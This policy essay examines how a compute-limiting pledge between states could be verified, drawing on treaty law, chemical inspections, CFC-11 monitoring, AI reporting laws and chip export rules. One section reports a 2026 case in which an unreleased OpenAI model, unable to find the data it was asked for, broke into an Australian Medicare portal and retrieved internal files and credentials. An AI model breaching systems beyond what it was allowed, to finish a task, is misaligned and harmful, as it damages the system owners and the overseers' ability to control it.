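State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct an act of the state. If a state-owned Chinese telecom company trained a model, for example, the training would be an act of the Chinese state only if officials had directed it.

A state can still break its own duty when private people do harm. Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the International Court of Justice later found no proof that Iran had sent them. But it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, and for the occupation itself once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it. A government that discovered a company's secret training run and gave the model to its armed forces might become responsible for the company's conduct in the same way.

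Due diligence is the duty to take reasonable care over what others do. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the Uruguay River, the court held that a state must have suitable rules and enforce them with some vigilance. A tribunal on the law of the sea added in 2011 that riskier activities require more care. Ignorance can be a defence, but courts do not have to accept a state's claim that it did not know. After mines damaged two British warships in Albanian waters in 1946, the court never established who had laid them, but it inferred from circumstantial evidence, including Albania's close watch on the channel, that Albania must have known about the mines.

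A state's responsibility for what companies do depends on how its compute pledge is worded. If each state promises to declare every large training run on its territory, an incomplete declaration is the state's own breach, even if a company deceived it. If each promises only to take reasonable measures to make companies report, a careless government can argue that its measures were reasonable. The first wording gives a rival more reason to trust the declarations, but it holds an honest government responsible for a company's deception. A sensible compromise would require complete declarations but give a government a short period to correct an omission after learning of it.

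### Foreign inspectors in private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, opened thousands of private plants to foreign inspectors. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used in inks but can be turned into mustard gas in one step. A plant that handles more than one tonne of it in a year must report this to its government. The government passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which can inspect plants handling more than ten tonnes a year.

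The inspectors give this class of plant at least 48 hours' notice and can stay for four days. They compare the company's records with its equipment and stocks, and the company can shield details unrelated to the convention. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year among roughly 5,000 eligible plants, so an average plant could expect one about every 20 years. There are far fewer large data centres, and the same number of inspections would cover each of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's survey more than twice a year.

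Each member must also make the ban part of its criminal law and apply it to its citizens abroad. The United States was slow to do this. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the necessary law until October 1998, and inspectors first entered American commercial plants in May 2000.

The American constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. If an owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant by showing that the OPCW chose the plant through its normal procedures. It does not need evidence of wrongdoing, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause. A rival state that relied on secret intelligence might refuse to give an American judge enough evidence for one.

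Congress also protected trade secrets. Companies' reports are exempt from public-records requests, officials who leak them commit a crime, and a company can sue the US government for damages if an international inspector steals its secrets. Extending this right to sue to AI companies could be expensive for the government, since a stolen model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

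Other American rules weaken the inspections themselves. The president may refuse any inspection that could threaten national security, and samples may not leave the country for analysis. If the United States insisted on a similar right to refuse inspections in a compute pledge, China would want one too, and either could use it to keep inspectors out of any data centre with military customers.

The chemical industry helped design the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections and supported its ratification, partly because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that haven't joined. AI companies might support a compute pledge for a similar reason if it made it easier for companies in participating countries to rent chips across borders.

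### CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11, a gas that factories once widely used to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, China promised to end production for such uses by 2010. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the amount in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012, and concluded that the source was probably in East Asia.

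The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, largely because it was cheap. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues published an analysis of wind patterns and readings from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017, mostly around Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The stations could not detect emissions from most of the rest of China, so the researchers could not locate the source of the remainder.

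China's environment ministry inspected more than a thousand companies in 2018 but reported illegal CFC-11 at only about ten. Officials seized a small fraction of the amount that the measurements implied. Beijing later tightened its monitoring of plants that produce the main raw material, and courts began to convict offenders, including a company in Zhejiang that had bought about 850 tonnes of CFC-11. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, slightly below their level before the rise.

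The central government probably did not know the scale of the problem at first, and acted once foreign measurements made it hard to deny. Some local officials seem to have avoided looking into it. One manager told the campaigners that officials phoned to warn his factory before city inspectors arrived. A rival state that saw only the emissions could not have told whether the central government or a county office had failed.

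The response in this case is encouraging, but detection was slow. About six years passed between the start of the rise in emissions and the point when scientists identified eastern China as a source. The measurements worked because the gas drifted abroad, where foreign scientists could sample it without permission. A training run has no equivalent, and the nearest substitute, chip accounting, depends partly on records that companies control. Beijing also gained nothing strategic from illegal foam, whereas it might want to protect a company training a leading AI model.

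### What governments can demand from AI developers

A government can pass on a declaration only if its companies have to supply the figures. The main laws differ in what they cover:

| Place | What brings a developer under the rules | What officials receive | Main gap for a compute pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks, and reports of serious incidents | Models kept off the EU market |
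| United States (federal) | No general reporting duty since January 2025 | Whatever companies volunteer | No right to routine figures |
| California | A model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Incident reports within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No duty to announce each run |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Incident reports within 72 hours | No duty to announce each run |
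| China | Public AI services that could influence opinion | A security assessment and a filing | Models trained for internal use |

The EU rule is closest to the pledge in the example. Developers have two weeks to notify officials, starting when they meet the threshold or learn that they will, so officials can hear of a run before it ends. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand documents, test a model, order a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover American and Chinese developers that offer models in Europe, but not a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own researchers.

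The US order of October 2023 went further in one respect, by also requiring companies to report large computing clusters and their locations. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that presidents have used to gather information from industry. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before that rule was final. The US government now has less right to routine information about American training runs than the EU does. A later president could try to revive the reporting requirement, so the gap results from a political choice as well as a lack of power.

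US state laws fill only part of the gap. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. It defines a critical incident narrowly, mostly requiring death, injury or a catastrophic danger. Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI. But US states cannot make treaties, and their officials have no duty to collect data in the form a foreign government might need.

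In September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Auditors could help check a declaration if companies let them share their findings with the government. A foreign government would still be relying on companies that could withdraw at any time.

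China's rules give officials wide powers over AI that reaches the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a provider must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion. Officials can inspect providers and make them explain their training data and methods. But the measures exempt research that companies do not offer to the Chinese public, so a company could train a model with 10^27 FLOP for internal use without filing anything under them. Beijing could probably find out how much compute the company used by asking, but a foreign government could not know whether it had asked.

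### How late Australia learned of a breach

An incident in 2026 shows how slowly information can move from a company to a government, even when the company reports it. In June OpenAI asked an unreleased model to research public spending on skin medicines in Victoria. According to the company's account, reproduced in Gibson (2026), *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, the model had trouble finding the figures, so it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands and retrieved internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

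Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

| Dates in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | 55 days | Apparently nobody, until OpenAI's security team recorded the incident during a review of old tests |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI, but not Australia |
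| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | At first only an unread inbox, then the agency concerned, but not the prime minister's office |

OpenAI sent its warning to a public tip-off address that the agency checked once a day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that six days later the company published six other reports of misbehaving models, but not this one. OpenAI's reporting framework put cases affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track". The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted at a parliamentary hearing that it is better to inform people early with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

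Partial information can be wrong. In its September email, as quoted by Information Age, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A government that passed the first account on to a rival would have had to correct itself within three weeks, and the rival might have wondered whether the error was deliberate.

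A strict deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report to Australia within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would still have waited about 58 days, because the company took 55 days to notice the intrusion. Even if the United States had promised to report such incidents, it could not have told Australia about this one during those 55 days. An incident pledge therefore needs rules on how closely companies monitor their own tests, as well as deadlines. Detection is less of a problem for declarations of training runs, because a company may overlook one intrusion among billions of test runs but not a job that occupies 100,000 chips for a month.

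OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has promised such a duty and a regulator that can impose penalties, but no duty exists yet, and the government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. The review he accepted asks officials only to consider deadlines for reporting, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

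### Smuggled chips

Reporting laws work poorly on people who are already breaking another law. The United States has barred exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but traders have smuggled many in. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A cluster of 140,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about three weeks, though the smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers.

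Chinese companies that hold chips in breach of American export rules have not necessarily broken Chinese law, so Beijing could order them to declare the chips under a compute pledge. But a full declaration would give Washington evidence about the suppliers. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing that declarations need only give the number and location of chips, and that neither government would use them in export cases. American prosecutors and members of Congress would probably object because this would amount to an amnesty.

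The largest current case involves Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that imported more chips than Nvidia's staff could find. On 24 November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist. It cited a "significant risk" that the three entities listed under Malaysia were involved in diverting advanced hardware, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). American and Singaporean authorities are still investigating. According to Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026), The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre for the Chinese company Alibaba. If so, Alibaba could have used the chips without anyone taking them to China.

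### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could often rent advanced chips instead of smuggling them. An American rule of October 2023 barred exports of such chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting out time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that training models for Chinese companies on rented chips could be a sign of military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). It did not ban such rentals outright.

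The rule that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 16 November 2026 goes much further. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its main parts:

- Suppliers need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power.
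- The limit covers both single sites and linked sites that share work.
- Data centres already providing that much must get a licence within 90 days to continue.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier files monthly reports.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American government's measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the rule covers customers far too small to matter under the example pledge. A Chinese developer renting 100,000 chips in batches just under the limit would need about 133 sites, and linking them would make the rule apply to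 the total.

The rule also covers deliberate ignorance. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" under American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. If a data centre cannot or will not identify its customers, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. A compute pledge could apply the same test to governments, so that a state that had good reason to suspect a large training run and did not ask about it would count as having known.

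Whether the United States has the power to enforce all of this is less clear. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, and Congress considered a bill to extend BIS's authority but did not pass it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions the rule's legal basis. BIS has also said that the 2023 rule already covered renting, which National Law Review openly doubts. If a court agreed with the sceptics, the United States would know more about foreign data centres than before but might be unable to make them comply.

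The monthly reports on American-owned recipients in the five countries may be the most useful part for verification. Each must name the parties, their ultimate parent companies and the destination, and give the number of chips and their computing power. Together they would form a partial register of new chips abroad. But the United States collects this information to deny compute to China, so Beijing has little reason to cooperate or to trust the figures.

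### Countries that host data centres

A host government may know little about who uses the data centres on its territory. Malaysia's trade ministry does not yet have details of data centres' customers based in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst quoted there, called this understandable because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators rent out only space, power and cooling, so they may not know who uses the chips.

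The government plans to require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The digital ministry expects a bill on data centres to reach parliament in 2027. But the chip disclosures will cover only chips under US export controls, so a data centre with 100,000 Huawei chips might be detectable only through its electricity use, if at all. The rules are better suited to enforcing US export controls than to verifying a compute pledge, which would require counting every chip regardless of its maker.

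Host governments also have money at stake. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and China and Singapore were its largest foreign investors after the United States. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites an estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that in the worst case the American curbs could cut growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027. A government in this position has a reason not to ask who its data centres' customers are. But it also has reason to cooperate, because the Commerce Department has said it could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or blacklisting. Malaysia has told operators not to serve the seven blacklisted entities, and its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, has promised to comply with the rules.

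A treaty binds only the countries that accept it, so a pledge between two states would create no duties for Malaysia. Each party could order its own companies to report runs on chips they rent abroad, but its inspectors could not enter a building in Johor without Malaysia's permission. The 1987 missile treaty had the same problem because many American missiles were in Western Europe. The United States signed a separate agreement with Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany that allowed Soviet inspectors onto their territory. The parties to a compute pledge could sign similar agreements with the main host countries, which might accept inspections more readily in exchange for easier access to chips.

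### Beijing's control over its companies

Western officials often assume that China can make its companies keep a pledge more easily than the United States can. There is good evidence for this when the government wants something from a particular large company. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share offering two days before trading was due to begin. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion for its handling of data. Neither company publicly fought the decision. If Beijing demanded training records from Alibaba or DeepSeek, it would probably get them within days, while an American agency might spend months in court.

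Beijing has more trouble with small companies that local officials protect, as the CFC-11 case showed. In a larger case, in 2017, the central government closed illegal furnaces that could produce about 140 million tonnes of low-grade steel a year, more than the annual output of the United States. Official statistics had omitted most of that production. Closing the furnaces took only about six months once Beijing made it a priority, but they had operated for years before that.

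Bitcoin mining is a closer comparison because it also uses large numbers of specialised chips. China banned it in 2021. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from over 40% that spring to zero in July, then returned to about 22% in September. They relied on miners' internet addresses, so some of the apparent fall and recovery may reflect miners hiding their location. Even so, the ban had not ended mining in China. Covert miners could spread their machines across many small sites because the machines work independently, whereas a 10^26 FLOP training run needs far more coordination.

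Beijing's control is therefore probably strongest over the few companies that can afford a frontier training run, which also matter most for the example pledge. It is weaker over chip traders and small data centres, so Beijing's register of chips might be less accurate than its list of training runs. In the United States, the difficulty is with the largest companies. The government may learn of their runs from the press or from staff, but no standing rule requires the companies to report them.

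A state with more control over its companies is also less believable when it says it did not know what they were doing. If Alibaba trained an undeclared model, few people in Washington would believe that the Chinese government had been unable to find out. The two states could treat the omission like a gap in chip records, which becomes a breach if the state does not explain it within an agreed time. For example, after one state named a company or site, the other might have 14 days to question the company and correct its declaration.
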